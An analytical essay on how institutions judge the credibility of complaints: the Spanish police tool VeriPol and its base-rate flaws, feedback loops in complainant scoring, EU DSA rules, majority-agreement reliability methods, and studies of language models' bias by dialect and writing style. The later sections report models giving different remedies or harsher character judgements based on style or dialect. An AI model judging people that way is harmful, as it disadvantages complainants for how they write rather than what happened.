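VeriPol estimated, from the text alone, the probability that a report of a violent robbery or a snatched bag was false. Miguel Camacho-Collados, a mathematician and former police inspector in Granada, helped develop it because his colleagues were losing time on robberies that had never happened. In Scientific American's *An Algorithm That Can Spot When People Lie to the Police*, he explains that some people invent a robbery to claim on their insurance and others to avoid telling their family they have lost something valuable.

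In *Applying automatic text-based detection of deceptive language to police reports*, Quijano-Sánchez, Liberatore and colleagues (2018) trained the program on 1,122 Spanish robbery reports from 2015, 534 true and 588 false. An officer with long experience of interrogation spent two years sorting the reports and left out many he could not classify with confidence. According to Scientific American, the police had closed all these cases because either a court had convicted the thief or the complainant had confessed to inventing the robbery.

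The program counted the words, sentences and parts of speech in each report, and ignored any word that appeared in 1% of reports or fewer. A statistical procedure then picked out the features that best separated true reports from false ones and gave each a weight. To score a new report, VeriPol added up its weighted features and a constant, and converted the total *s* into a probability:

P(false) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s))

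The word "lawyer" had a weight of 0.43, which multiplied the odds that the report was false by about 1.5 (*e*^0.43). "Bus" had a weight of −0.52 and cut the odds by about 40%. "Insurance", "iPhone", "helmet", "behind" and repeated mentions of "two hundred" also raised the odds, while "beard", "neighbour", "doctor" and "landing" lowered them. The constant was 0.15, which on its own gives a 54% probability that the report is false, although the developers take it to mean that every report starts out presumed true.

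### What the words measured

Some of the weights make sense. A person planning an insurance claim has a reason to mention the policy and the model of the phone. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues conclude more generally that liars focus on the stolen objects, while honest people focus on the attack and the attacker. The model also scored short reports and reports with many negations as more likely to be false. These negations included statements that the victim could not see the robber or did not go to a doctor.

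But an honest woman would say the same if a man in a motorcycle helmet had grabbed her bag from behind and ridden off. In Pettigrew's terms, she lacks evidence, and the program treats this lack as a reason to doubt her sincerity.

The way the developers chose their true reports may have made this worse. If a report counted as true only when the police had caught the thief, many of those reports probably came from victims who had seen him well enough to help. More than 80% of Spanish robbery cases from 2015 remained open, and a victim who never saw her attacker's face had little chance of getting a conviction, so few reports like hers could have entered the training set as true. VeriPol may therefore have learned partly to distinguish robberies the police could solve from those they could not. The published tests cannot rule this out, because the test reports came from the same set.

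The false reports were also a selected sample. In *Three predictive policing approaches in Spain*, a University of Valencia study commissioned by a human rights organisation, Martínez Garay, Boix Palop and colleagues (2024) point out that these were lies that officers had exposed. The program had no examples of lies that fool experienced officers.

Moreover, police officers wrote the reports in their own words after hearing the complainants' stories. "We never do a strict transcription of what the complainant says", one officer explains in *Spanish police plan to extend use of its lie-detector*, a 2020 investigation by AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decisions. Officers begin most sentences with "that", and may rewrite even a complaint typed into an online form. Language models also respond to the style of a complaint, but the style of these reports came from the police.

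An officer who doubts a story may write it up more briefly, and Martínez Garay and colleagues worry that VeriPol would then present the officer's doubt as a finding. An investigator who saw a thin report and a high score might treat them as two separate reasons for suspicion, even though both came from the same officer's impression. Officers could also lower the score. One told AlgorithmWatch that the word "pocketknife" could be enough for VeriPol to class a report as true.

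### How many flagged reports are false

To test VeriPol, its developers trained it on all the reports but one, had it score the one they had left out, and repeated this for every report. It flagged 52 of the 534 true reports as false (9.7%) and missed 43 of the 588 false ones (7.3%). Two expert officers who read 659 of the same reports called 37% and 61% of the true ones false, while VeriPol flagged 11% of the true reports in that sample. VeriPol was therefore less likely than either officer to label a robbery victim's true report false, which counts in its favour.

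The error rates may be somewhat too low. The published settings imply that every round of the test used the same 160 features, which suggests that the developers chose the features using all the reports, including the ones they then held out for testing.

A bigger problem is that 52% of the test reports were false. With that mix, 91% of VeriPol's flags (545 of 597) were correct. But this percentage depends on the base rate, the share of all robbery reports that are false. AlgorithmWatch obtained figures from the Ministry of the Interior for 2019, when police ran 49,702 reports through VeriPol and concluded, by that and other means, that 2,338 (4.7%) were false. At that rate, 47 of every 1,000 reports are false, and VeriPol flags 44 of them, along with 93 of the 953 true ones. Only 32% of the flagged reports are false, so about two in three flagged complainants really were robbed.

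| Share of reports that are false | False reports flagged, per 1,000 reports | True reports flagged, per 1,000 reports | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 528 | 42 | 93% |
| 52% (training set) | 486 | 46 | 91% |
| 9.5% | 88 | 88 | 50% |
| 4.7% (police figure, 2019) | 44 | 93 | 32% |

The program is equally accurate in every row. A flag is always 9.5 times as likely for a false report as for a true one. This makes a flag strong evidence that a report is false, but at the 2019 rate true reports outnumber false ones by 20 to 1. If the training error rates held in practice, VeriPol flagged about 4,600 true reports that year.

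AlgorithmWatch gives different error rates, with 5% of true reports flagged and 11% of false ones missed, which would make 47% of flags correct. These appear to be the error rates for the 659-report sample, swapped. If 11% of true reports are flagged and 5% of false ones are missed, 30% of flags would be correct.

The 4.7% counts only the false complaints that police detected. A ministry source told AlgorithmWatch that police list a complaint as false only once the complainant admits it, so someone who lies and never admits it is counted as a robbery victim. If the real share was about twice that, at 9.5%, half the flags were correct.

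VeriPol's developers put the share of false reports far higher, at roughly 57%. They reasoned that the department best at exposing false reports had found that proportion in 2015, with 154 proven cases, and that most robberies in the country remained unsolved. Both reasons are weak. One department's figure is little evidence about the others, whose rates ran from zero to 20%, and Martínez Garay and colleagues object that a robbery by a stranger that is over in seconds is hard to solve. If 57% of reports were false, 93% of VeriPol's flags would be correct. An officer therefore cannot tell how likely a flag is to be correct without knowing what share of reports are false, and that share cannot be estimated from the number of flags unless VeriPol's error rates are the same outside the training set.

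Officers could wrongly suspect fewer victims by acting only on high scores. The developers note that the true reports VeriPol flagged mostly scored close to 50%, and they recommend that officers adjust the threshold with experience. A higher threshold would also miss more false reports, and officers would need to know the outcomes of past flags to choose it well.

### The pilot in Murcia and Málaga

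In June 2017 the police tried VeriPol for a week in each of two cities. Two officers specialising in false reports went to each city to install the program, train the local officers and supervise. The program scored all new robbery reports and all still-open cases from 2017. Of the complainants whom officers interrogated after a flag, 83.54% confessed to lying. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues treat this as the minimum share of correct flags, since some liars may not have confessed.

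The pilot percentage covers only the people whom officers interrogated, so it does not show that most flagged reports were false. The developers do not report how many reports VeriPol scored in the pilot or how many it flagged. If officers called in only the complainants with the highest scores, or those who seemed suspicious for other reasons, most of the people they interrogated could have been lying even though most flagged reports were true. The pilot result is compatible with the 32% in the table. Some confessions may also have been false. The developers count every confession as a correct flag, although their own review of earlier research includes a study of false confessions during interrogation.

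Liberatore, Quijano-Sánchez and Camacho-Collados, in *Applications of Data Science in Policing*, count 31 false robbery cases closed in Murcia and 49 in Málaga during the pilot, compared with averages of 3.33 and 12.14 for the whole of June in earlier years. But the pilot covered a backlog going back to January, and it brought in specialists. No police station got the specialists without the program, so the comparison cannot show how much the program contributed. The counts are uncertain too, because the 2018 paper also gives them as 25 and 39. Its success rate for Málaga, 84.78%, fits 39 confessions from 46 people, but 49 confessions would not give that rate for any whole number of people.

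All 21 officers who answered a survey after the pilot thought VeriPol could be useful and favoured extending it to other crimes.

### Six years of use

The National Police introduced VeriPol in 2018 and used it on about 84,000 complaints in the first two years. Investigators could choose whether to run it and how to use the score. If they suspected a lie, they called the complainant back for questioning. Police managers told Martínez Garay and colleagues that they would rather accept some false reports than treat a real victim as a liar. They also said they trained officers to remember that the complainant might be innocent.

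Nobody checked whether VeriPol remained accurate. Its developers had let the police use it for free but wanted payment for maintaining it, and the two sides had not reached an agreement by late 2022. The police added about a thousand reports in the first year and none after that, although what thieves steal and the words people use for it change. Use of the program fell to 3,762 reports in the first ten months of 2022. The police knew of 511 false robbery reports from that period but could not say whether VeriPol had helped detect any of them.

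It is unclear how many complaints VeriPol flagged as false. A ministry source told AlgorithmWatch that it flagged about one in 20, but at the published error rates it would have flagged nearly one in 10 even if every complaint had been true. The source may have meant the share of complaints that police eventually recorded as false, which was about one in 20.

During the pilot, the developers counted a rise in detected false reports as a success. After the launch, the ministry counted a fall as a success, taking it as a sign that VeriPol was deterring liars. Martínez Garay and colleagues point out that these two measures contradict each other. They also doubt that VeriPol had a deterrent effect. The number of false robbery reports had been falling since 2015, and a legal reform that year, as the Supreme Court interpreted it in 2018, had made most of them unpunishable, so police may have stopped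 recording them.

Between 2014 and 2022, the share of robbery reports that police recorded as false stayed between about 2.4% and 5%. The researchers argue that if VeriPol could detect nine out of ten false reports, there were few to detect, and if more than half of all reports were false, as its developers supposed, it was failing to find them. This argument is weaker for the later years, when police used the program less, but in 2019 they ran nearly 50,000 reports through it and still recorded fewer than one in 20 as false.

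The police stopped using VeriPol on 21 October 2024. The Ministry of the Interior said the program lacked validity in judicial proceedings, according to *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol* by Civio, a Spanish investigative newsroom. That explanation leaves open whether the program had treated complainants fairly. Civio had asked for technical information in February 2023. Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to provide it, and the ministry sent links to press releases.

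VeriPol's false dismissal rate, the share of well-founded complaints that police rejected or ignored because of its score, is therefore unknown. It may have been low, since the few officers Martínez Garay and colleagues could reach gave the score little weight. Police also solve few street robberies, so a victim they disbelieved may have lost little chance of seeing the thief caught. But they could still call her back to the station and question her about her honesty.

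### Scoring the person

VeriPol did not track who was complaining. Other systems score the complainant instead. The score is sometimes based on records she had no part in making, as when a doctor weighs a risk score against what a patient says, and sometimes on her own past complaints.

In August 2018 the *Washington Post* reported that Facebook had begun rating its users' trustworthiness on a scale from zero to one. Facebook let users report news stories as false and sent some of those stories to outside fact-checkers. Tessa Lyons, who managed its work against misinformation, told the newspaper that people often reported a story as false merely because they disagreed with it or wanted to hurt the publisher. If fact-checkers had confirmed someone's earlier reports, Facebook might give that person's later reports more weight than those of someone who flagged true and false stories alike. The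 company objected to the article's headline, denied that it had a single reputation score for each user, and said it had only built a defence against people who flagged news indiscriminately. It did not publish a formula, and users could not see their ratings.

The reasoning is sound within limits, since a flag from someone who flags everything carries no information. The rating also drew on fact-checkers' verdicts, which were independent of the user's own conduct. But fact-checkers could examine only a small fraction of what users flagged, and in January 2025 Facebook's parent company, Meta, announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. Where fact-checking ends, there are no new verdicts with which to update such a rating.

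### A score that cannot recover

Suppose a housing office rates its tenants by their past complaints. Two tenants, both entirely honest, have filed ten complaints each. The first lives on a corridor with a camera, and investigators uphold six of her complaints. The second has no camera outside her door, so she can prove less, and they uphold three. The office uses a common formula:

score = (upheld + 1) ÷ (filed + 2)

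The added numbers give every newcomer a score of one half and keep a single result from moving the score to zero or one. The first tenant gets 7 ÷ 12, or 0.58, and the second gets 4 ÷ 12, or 0.33. To save time, the office stops investigating complaints from anyone who scores below 0.4.

The second tenant can no longer regain her standing, because nobody will investigate her new complaints. If the office leaves them out of the calculation, her score stays at 0.33. If it counts them as filed but not upheld, ten more will lower her score to 0.18. Two upheld complaints in a row would have raised it to 0.43.

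Meanwhile, the share of investigated complaints that the office upholds rises from 45% to 60%, because it now investigates only the first tenant's. The figures leave out every well-founded complaint from the second tenant, so the office sees what looks like better targeting and has no sign that it made a mistake.

This can happen without a camera. Suppose all tenants are honest and investigators can confirm any given complaint half the time. By chance alone, 17% of tenants will have three or fewer of their first ten complaints upheld, and the office will stop investigating their complaints. If the office applies the cut-off from the first complaint, one unconfirmed complaint gives a tenant a score of 1 ÷ 3, so half the tenants lose their right to an investigation after a single attempt.

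The formula estimates, as intended, the chance that investigators will uphold the next complaint, which would be useful for planning their workload. But the office is wrong to read the score as an estimate of honesty. Both tenants complain only when something has happened, and a complaint that nobody could confirm may still be true.

### When the law requires a suspension

The Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, gives people ways to notify a platform of illegal content and to complain about its decisions. Under Article 23, the platform must suspend processing notices or complaints from anyone who frequently submits "manifestly unfounded" ones. It must warn the person first, and the suspension may last only for a reasonable period.

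The word "manifestly" narrows the rule. According to the Act's preamble, a notice is manifestly unfounded if a layperson could see that it is unfounded without any substantive analysis. The second tenant's seven unsuccessful complaints would not meet that standard, since investigators had to look into them and merely failed to confirm them. A platform that counted every rejected notice against its sender would be applying a much harsher rule than the Act's.

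Article 23 also requires the platform to assess each case individually. It has to consider how many unfounded notices the person sent in a given period, what proportion of her notices were unfounded, how serious the misuse was and, where it can tell, what she intended. Considering the proportion protects someone who reports often and is usually right. The time limit on suspensions matters most for the feedback loop, because once a suspension ends, the platform has to process the person's notices again and she can build a better record.

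The platform still decides which notices were unfounded. Its moderators might not recognise a regional insult and might think posts that use it are obviously harmless. If a user keeps reporting those posts, the company whose judgement she is disputing may warn her and then suspend her notices. Organisations with the Act's "trusted flagger" status, whose notices platforms must handle first, are better protected. If a platform thinks one of them sends too many inaccurate notices, a public regulator can investigate, and the organisation can respond before the regulator revokes its status. An individual has no comparable right to a regulator's investigation before the platform suspends her notices.

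### Reliability as agreement

Often nobody knows which reports were right. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating people's reliability in such cases from how far they agree with one another. In one of their examples, five anaesthetists had rated patients' fitness for an operation, and there were no correct ratings to compare theirs with. Researchers now use the method, and many others based on it, to combine the judgements of large numbers of people, including those who label data for machine learning.

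A simple version first takes the majority's answer to each question as provisionally true. It works out how often each person matches these answers, then recalculates the probable answers, giving more weight to people who matched more often. It repeats the last two steps until the results settle.

Suppose five users judge whether ten posts are abusive. All five judge six of the posts correctly. The other four contain a coded slur that only two of the users recognise, because people use it against their community. Those two call the posts abusive and the other three call them harmless. The method at first adopts the three users' answers, so they match it on all ten posts, while the other two match it on six. The same formula as before then gives each of the three a reliability of 0.92 and each of the two a reliability of 0.58.

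In the next step, each judgement from one of the three multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.92 ÷ 0.08, or about 11, and each judgement from one of the two by only 0.58 ÷ 0.42, or about 1.4. If a disputed post started at even odds and all five users were 80% reliable, the two objections would leave a 20% probability that it was abusive. With the new weights, the odds are 1.4² to 11³, which is a probability of about 0.15%. Repeating the steps changes almost nothing. On later posts, it would take eight people with the minority's rating to outweigh one person with the majority's.

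Dawid and Skene's full method estimates each person's errors separately for each kind of case. Here it would estimate that the two users rarely miss real abuse but often mistake harmless posts for abuse. It would thus attribute a bias to them solely because most people disagreed with them about the slur.

The method assumes that people make mistakes independently. If the three users were each 80% reliable and their mistakes were independent, they would all be wrong on the same four posts about four times in a billion, and it would be reasonable to blame the other two. But the three share a gap in their knowledge, and adding more users with the same gap would not help. The housing office in the earlier example gave little weight to its tenants' agreement because it suspected them of a common bias. This method has the opposite flaw, since it does not account for a blind spot shared by the majority.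 If someone who knew the slur checked the four posts, the ratings would be reversed, with 0.92 for the two and 0.58 for the three.

Some newer systems look for agreement between usual opponents instead of simply following the majority. In Community Notes, a program on the social network X, volunteers write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note publicly only if raters who have usually disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful. Meta adopted X's published algorithm as the starting point for the system that replaced its American fact-checkers. Requiring this kind of agreement helps an outnumbered minority that can persuade some of its usual opponents, but it does much less for two people who know something that hardly anyone else does. Volunteers on X must also earn the right to write notes by giving other people's notes ratings that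 match the system's eventual decisions.

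## Judging a complaint by how it is written

Anyone with access to VeriPol could look up how much the word "bus" or "lawyer" counted. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, has no such list. An office gives it a single text containing both the instructions and the complaint, and the model calculates how probable each continuation is. If the instructions ask for a 0, 1 or 2, it calculates a probability for each digit, and every word of the complaint can shift those probabilities. "The caretaker entered my flat on the 4th without my permission" and "caretaker come in my flat on the 4th, nobody asked me" report the same event, but they are different inputs, and no step in the calculation separates what happened from how the tenant described it.

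Models learn these probabilities from enormous amounts of human writing, in which vocabulary and grammar correlate with who the writer is and how other people treat them. If the people who wrote those texts tended to dismiss ungrammatical letters, a model can learn to do the same without being instructed to.

The way a complaint is written can also affect which facts reach the person deciding it. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six models and found that they are more likely to continue a text in standard American English even when the text so far is entirely in African American English, a dialect with over 30 million speakers. This tendency was strongest with double negatives such as "ain't nobody". If an office uses a model to summarise complaints, "ain't nobody come about the lock" may reach the official reworded, and a model that misread the double negative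 would reverse the meaning.

Some features of the writing bear on whether to believe a complaint. An account that contradicts itself, for example, is weaker evidence than a consistent one. But spelling and politeness seem much less relevant to whether a bank should refund a fee.

### One complaint in 36 styles

A matched-guise test keeps the facts of a message fixed, varies how they are expressed and compares the responses. Psychologists introduced it in 1960, using recordings of speakers. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) applied it to consumer complaints about financial companies, taken from a public database kept by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US federal agency.

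Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, each rewrote every complaint in 36 styles, under instructions to preserve every fact. The styles combined two ages, three kinds of place, two levels of education and three levels of social and economic status. Priest explored the method on 2,000 complaints, then wrote down the hypotheses and the planned analysis before running the main test once on 1,000 new complaints, which produced 72,000 rewritten texts. Writing the plan first prevents a researcher from picking out whichever differences look striking afterwards.

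Three systems then chose between no action, a correction without money, and money. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each judged the versions they had written. Jev, from the company TypeSafe, scored both sets by giving a probability for each outcome. The two OpenAI models are small and, as of late 2026, old, so the results may not hold for the strongest current models.

The instructions also included a base rate, according to which banks typically find that 66% of complaints need no action, because of "customer error, misunderstanding, or no violation", and only 3% need compensation. These percentages come from the companies' own responses to earlier complaints, which no independent adjudicator had confirmed. The instructions were the same for every style, so they cannot explain differences between styles. But they show how easily an office can build the accused party's opinion of complainants into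 the system that judges their complaints.

Complaints written in the style of older, college-educated or higher-status people got slightly more generous remedies, and place made no detectable difference. Priest had predicted 12 differences and confirmed nine. On the new complaints, no system's rate of monetary awards differed between styles by more than half a percentage point. The largest gap was 0.47 points, between GPT-4o-mini's rates for the college and high-school styles. GPT-4o-mini awarded money in 8.6% of cases overall, so that gap means roughly 88 awards per 1,000 complaints in the college style and 84 in the high-school style. GPT-5-mini awarded money in 11.4% of cases, so a half-point gap would be about 4% of its awards, compared with about 6% of GPT-4o-mini's.

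The half-point ceiling does not hold for all the data. When Priest added the 2,000 exploratory complaints, GPT-4o-mini's gap between high-status and low-status styles was 0.84 percentage points, so the low-status versions got money 8.3% less often. A customer would never notice this difference, but over a million complaints in the low-status style, it would mean 8,400 fewer awards.

### The same complaint, a different answer

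The gap between two groups is an average, so a complaint awarded money only in the college style cancels out one awarded money only in the high-school style. Priest therefore also measured how often two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money. This happened 3.8% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 6.3% with GPT-5-mini. With Jev, it happened 2.6% to 3.3% of the time when the threshold was set to award money as often as each OpenAI model did.

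These percentages look small partly because most complaints get no money in any style. With GPT-4o-mini, only 8.6% of versions get money. When two versions of a complaint get different results, the first is the one that gets money half the time, so 1.9% of all versions get money but would get none in another randomly chosen style. That is about 22% of the versions that get money.

| System | Versions awarded money | Two versions get different decisions | Winners that would lose in another style |
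|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 3.8% | 22% |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 6.3% | 28% |
| Jev, on GPT-4o-mini's versions | 8.6% | 3.3% | 19% |
| Jev, on GPT-5-mini's versions | 11.4% | 2.6% | 11% |

If two versions of a complaint contain the same facts but get different remedies, at least one of the decisions is wrong. The audit cannot show which, because nobody established what the banks had done.

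Social style explains little of this instability. Priest attributed 1.6% of the variation in Jev's scores between versions of a complaint to the 36 styles, counting only effects that appeared in both sets of rewrites. Another 12% came from random noise and the order in which the prompt listed the options, and 39% came mostly from chance wording in individual paraphrases. The largest share, 47%, depended on which model did the rewriting. Jev's most probable outcome was money for 6.6% of the versions that GPT-4o-mini wrote and 7.9% of those that GPT-5-mini wrote. This difference of 1.3 percentage points is larger than any between social styles, and it could matter to complainants who choose a chatbot to write for them.

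The rewriting models may have altered some facts, but that is probably not the main cause of the instability. Two other models compared a sample of GPT-4o-mini's rewrites with the originals. One flagged a change that could affect the remedy in 3.3% of the rewrites and the other in 11.7%, and they seldom flagged the same ones. Leaving out every rewrite that either model flagged reduced the instability only slightly, to 94% of its previous level for GPT-4o-mini.

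To check that the facts affected the systems' decisions at all, Priest had 200 of the complaints edited in two opposite directions. One edit added a documented bank error with a dollar loss, and the other made the problem the customer's own fault. The gap in decisions between the two versions was 49 times the largest style gap in GPT-4o-mini, 75 times in Jev and 387 times in GPT-5-mini. This is good evidence that the systems decide mostly on substance. However, the test compares style with about the largest factual change one could make, and the outcome for a real complainant with no bank statement may depend on much finer distinctions.

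### Which features of style mattered

Before the test, Priest sorted the features of the texts into three groups: content, such as the evidence and the harm; structure, meaning coherence and chronology; and delivery, which included vocabulary, grammar, politeness and similar features that should not affect a remedy. Delivery contributed most to GPT-4o-mini's education and status gaps, about four to seven times as much as content. Structure contributed nearly as much as delivery. A clear order of events helps an investigator, so some of the educated style's advantage may come from features that an office can reasonably value.

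The education gap was also much larger in texts whose style made the supposed writer's education easy to recognise. Yet when Priest had GPT-4o-mini label the writer of each version, it labelled 92% of them college-educated and 96% young. Its decisions therefore depended on differences that its labels did not reflect. An office could not rule out this kind of profiling by asking the model to describe the writer of a complaint.

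### Rewriting every complaint into one style

If delivery causes the gaps, an office could standardize it before the decision. Priest tested this on 500 of the complaints by having GPT-4o-mini rewrite all 36 versions of each in plain, neutral, polite English with the events in order.

The rewriting cut GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94% and its status gap by 87%, measured in steps on the three-step scale of remedies. It had a smaller effect on the money awarded, where the education gap fell from 0.63 to 0.14 points and the status gap from 0.80 to 0.42. The model kept nearly all of its sensitivity to the facts.

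In Jev, the same rewriting reversed two of the gaps. Older and college-educated styles had been slightly ahead, and afterwards they were behind by nearly as much. The plain versions kept some of the original vocabulary, and Jev responded to it in a way nobody had predicted. An office that used the rewriting because it worked on another model could therefore create a new disadvantage while believing it had made the system fairer.

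Rewriting complaints in one standard style did not make individual decisions detectably more consistent either. A rewritten complaint is another paraphrase, with its own accidents of wording. Priest also tried three standard styles with a majority vote, but this reduced disagreement between GPT-4o-mini's monetary decisions only from 4.1% to 3.6%, which could be chance.

Standardising also has a drawback for complainants, because it makes them sound calmer than they are. Distress can be a sign that a customer is vulnerable, and some regulators expect firms to notice it. Priest recommends using the standardised version only for the automated decision and keeping the original for the record and for human reviewers.

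### Dialect and character

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, gave language models texts in African American English or standard American English and measured which adjectives the models associated with the speaker. GPT-4's top five for African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked explicitly about African Americans, its top five included "intelligent" and "brilliant". Training with human feedback had made models' statements about race more favourable but had no clear effect on their response to the dialect. Larger models showed more prejudice against the dialect than smaller ones.

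The researchers also had the models judge imaginary trials in which the only evidence was a text by the defendant that said nothing about the crime. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English.

Later studies found similar patterns in other dialects. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) showed ten models pairs of texts, one in standard German and one in a dialect such as Bavarian, and had them assign adjectives to the two writers. A score of 1 means the model assigned every "uneducated" word to the dialect writer and every "educated" word to the other, and 0 means no pattern. GPT-5-mini scored 1.0. When it had to choose which writer should apply for a job such as psychiatrist and which for one such as farm work, it scored 0.91, meaning about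 95% of its choices followed the stereotype. Standard German full of random errors produced a weaker effect than dialect on nearly every trait, so the models were not reacting only to text that looked wrong.

In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) put 260 statements into four varieties of English and measured how probable ten models made words like "reliable" or "risky" as descriptions of a prospective tenant, neighbour or roommate. All ten models associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with worse words than standard American English. Standard Nigerian English did better than standard American English for tenants, but worse as the relationship became more personal. Since speakers of Pidgin and of standard Nigerian English share a nationality, the prestige of a dialect seems to matter separately from the group it suggests. However,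 a language model generated the Nigerian sentences, and although two native speakers checked them, they may not reflect how Nigerians actually speak.

Studies disagree about whether naming the dialect increases or reduces bias. Bui and colleagues found that the label "writes in dialect" usually produced more bias than the dialect itself. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, report the same for African American English in some tests, and present this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues. But Hofmann and colleagues' 2024 study named a race, while the newer studies named a dialect. Both results could be right, because developers have worked hard to keep insults about racial groups out of models' output, and perhaps much less hard to keep out insults about ways of speaking.

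### Why character judgements move more than remedies

GPT-5-mini almost always gave the dialect writer the less educated job, but in Priest's audit, no gap between writing styles in its monetary awards reached half a point. Several differences between the studies help explain the contrast.

The first is how much other evidence the model had. In the imaginary trials, dialect multiplied the odds of conviction by about 1.34. The same multiplier would raise a complaint's chance of an award from 50% to 57%, but from 1% only to 1.3%. Most complaints contain enough facts to decide the outcome, so style can change the decision only in close cases. With GPT-4o-mini, 14.6% of complaints got different monetary decisions across their 36 versions, and the whole education gap of 0.47 percentage points came from those. Among these complaints the gap was about 3.2 points, half of what Hofmann and colleagues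 found in trials without any real evidence.

The effect of writing style also depends on the question. A model asked whether a writer is educated has little evidence besides the writing, whereas a model deciding on a refund can look at the fee. Character tests also often force a choice. If a model must label one of two writers uneducated, a very slight but consistent leaning produces the maximum bias score.

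Kondapally and colleagues had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets, each pair with the same meaning but in different dialects, for traits such as politeness and intelligence. When the models rated each tweet alone, the differences in ratings between dialects were mostly small to moderate, and largest for how articulate the writer seemed. When the models rated both tweets together, the differences generally grew, by an average of 52% in DeepSeek-V3.

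Priest did not test dialect, race, gender or English as a second language. The half-point result is about a model's impression of how older, richer or better-educated Americans write, and a complaint in African American English might lose more.

So the risk depends on what an office asks the model to do. A model that reads one complaint to decide whether the bank overcharged can use the facts in it. Rating how credible the complainant sounds, or ranking a hundred complaints by seriousness, is closer to the tasks in which dialect mattered most.

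### Typos, hesitation and drama

Unlike the remedy audit, *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) had correct answers to compare with for many of its cases, because doctors had already judged them. The researchers changed the wording of 208 patient cases but not the medical facts, then asked four models for advice, including GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 3. Models sometimes change their answer when asked the same thing twice, so the researchers counted only changes beyond this normal variation.

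| Change to the message | Advice on self-care at home changed | Patient wrongly told to manage at home |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatic wording | 12.9 points more often | 5.9 points more often |
| Hesitant wording | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |

Complaints are often dramatic, since people write them when they are angry or frightened. The last row makes it less certain that the models took emotional patients for exaggerators, as doctors sometimes do. Writing in lower case expresses neither drama nor doubt, yet it led to more wrong advice to stay at home than hesitant wording did. Gourabathina and colleagues interpret their results as a sign that the models are brittle, and do not claim that any particular change will reliably push the advice one way. Typos, for instance, often changed the advice but showed no clear overall tendency towards less care.

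After most of the changes, the models also made more errors of this kind for women than for men in their answers on whether to see a doctor. Two weaknesses of the study are that a small Llama model both wrote the hesitant and dramatic versions and classified the answers, and that all four models tested are now old. The main lesson for complaint handling is that a model's overall accuracy can stay about the same while more of its mistakes affect people who needed help.

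### Complaints drafted with AI

Complainants increasingly use chatbots to write their complaints, which hides some signs of education and dialect and introduces new ones. In October 2026 the Legal Ombudsman, which handles complaints about lawyers in England and Wales, published research on this practice. Shakespeare Martineau's *AI-Generated Complaints* (2026), a law firm article, reports that the Ombudsman found signs of AI in 51% of a sample of complaint files. Wrigleys Solicitors' *How Can Academy Trusts Proactively Prepare For And Respond To The Use* (2026), also a law firm article, reports that 54% of people who had made or considered a formal complaint about a regulated service had used AI in the process.

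The two percentages are close but measure different things. A file can show signs of AI when none was used, or show no signs when it was, and a person who used AI "along the way" may only have asked whether it was worth complaining. The figure also depends on who is surveyed. JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) found that 233 of 1,428 people with a recent legal dispute, or 16%, had discussed it with a chatbot.

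The number of complaints is also rising. The Legal Ombudsman received 14,259 in the year to March 2026, 37% more than the year before. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms, expected 228,600 new complaints in its current year, 15% more than it had budgeted for, according to LBC's *Cost of living and AI behind rising complaints, says financial ombudsman*. The service attributes the rise partly to AI and partly to the cost of living, but doesn't say how much each contributed. It is budgeting for 273,100 new complaints the following year.

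### When effort no longer signals seriousness

Writing a formal complaint used to take an evening and some research. TechRadar's *Everyone's got a free lawyer* describes that effort as a natural filter against spurious complaints. The filter worked to the extent that people with a real grievance were more willing to make the effort.

In the earlier housing example, 60% of wronged tenants and 10% of the others complained, so 120 of 200 complaints were well-founded. If chatbots raised these rates to 85% and 25%, the office would get 370 complaints, of which 170 would be well-founded. Wronged tenants would then be only 3.4 times as likely to complain as the others, down from 6 times, and the probability that a complaining tenant was wronged would fall from 60% to 46%.

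Fifty more wronged tenants have now complained. Not complaining is also better evidence that a tenant has not been wronged, since the share of wronged tenants among those who do not complain falls from 10% to about 5%. But if the office can investigate only 200 complaints and picks them at random, it will reach about 92 wronged tenants, down from all 120 who complained before. Without more staff, the office therefore helps fewer wronged tenants even though it has more information.

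The old filter was never fair, because it also stopped people with good grievances who lacked time, confidence or fluent English. Wrigleys Solicitors observe that parents who would not previously have felt able to complain about a school now can. It is less clear whether those most in need benefit most. The Legal Ombudsman found much higher AI use among younger, better-educated and richer people. However, the blog post *Generative complaints* suggests from American experience that the tools particularly help people who are less proficient in English. Both may be true, if poorer and less fluent people use chatbots less often but gain more when they do.

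Handlers also object to the length and content of some complaints. TechRadar, relaying reporting by the *Guardian*, mentions one of about 200 pages. Others cite laws that do not apply or court cases that do not exist. An invented court case is a good reason to ignore the legal argument it supports, but a tenant whose chatbot made up a precedent may still be right that the caretaker came in. Invented facts are more serious because they change her account of what happened, on which the rest of the complaint depends. A chatbot that turns "I think it was him" into "I witnessed him enter" makes her sound more certain than she was, and she may lose credibility when she cannot repeat the claim in an interview.

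Official guidance says that a complaint written with AI's help should be treated like any other, according to National Law Review's *Managing AI Complaints*. Several bodies have issued such guidance, including the Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator for data protection and freedom of information. The Legal Ombudsman's *Data Subject Access Requests, complex complaints and AI* (2026) says AI tools could be "a force for good". The ombudsman for Parliament and the health service publishes suggested prompts for complainants, so an office that marked people down for sounding like a chatbot could penalise them for following official advice.

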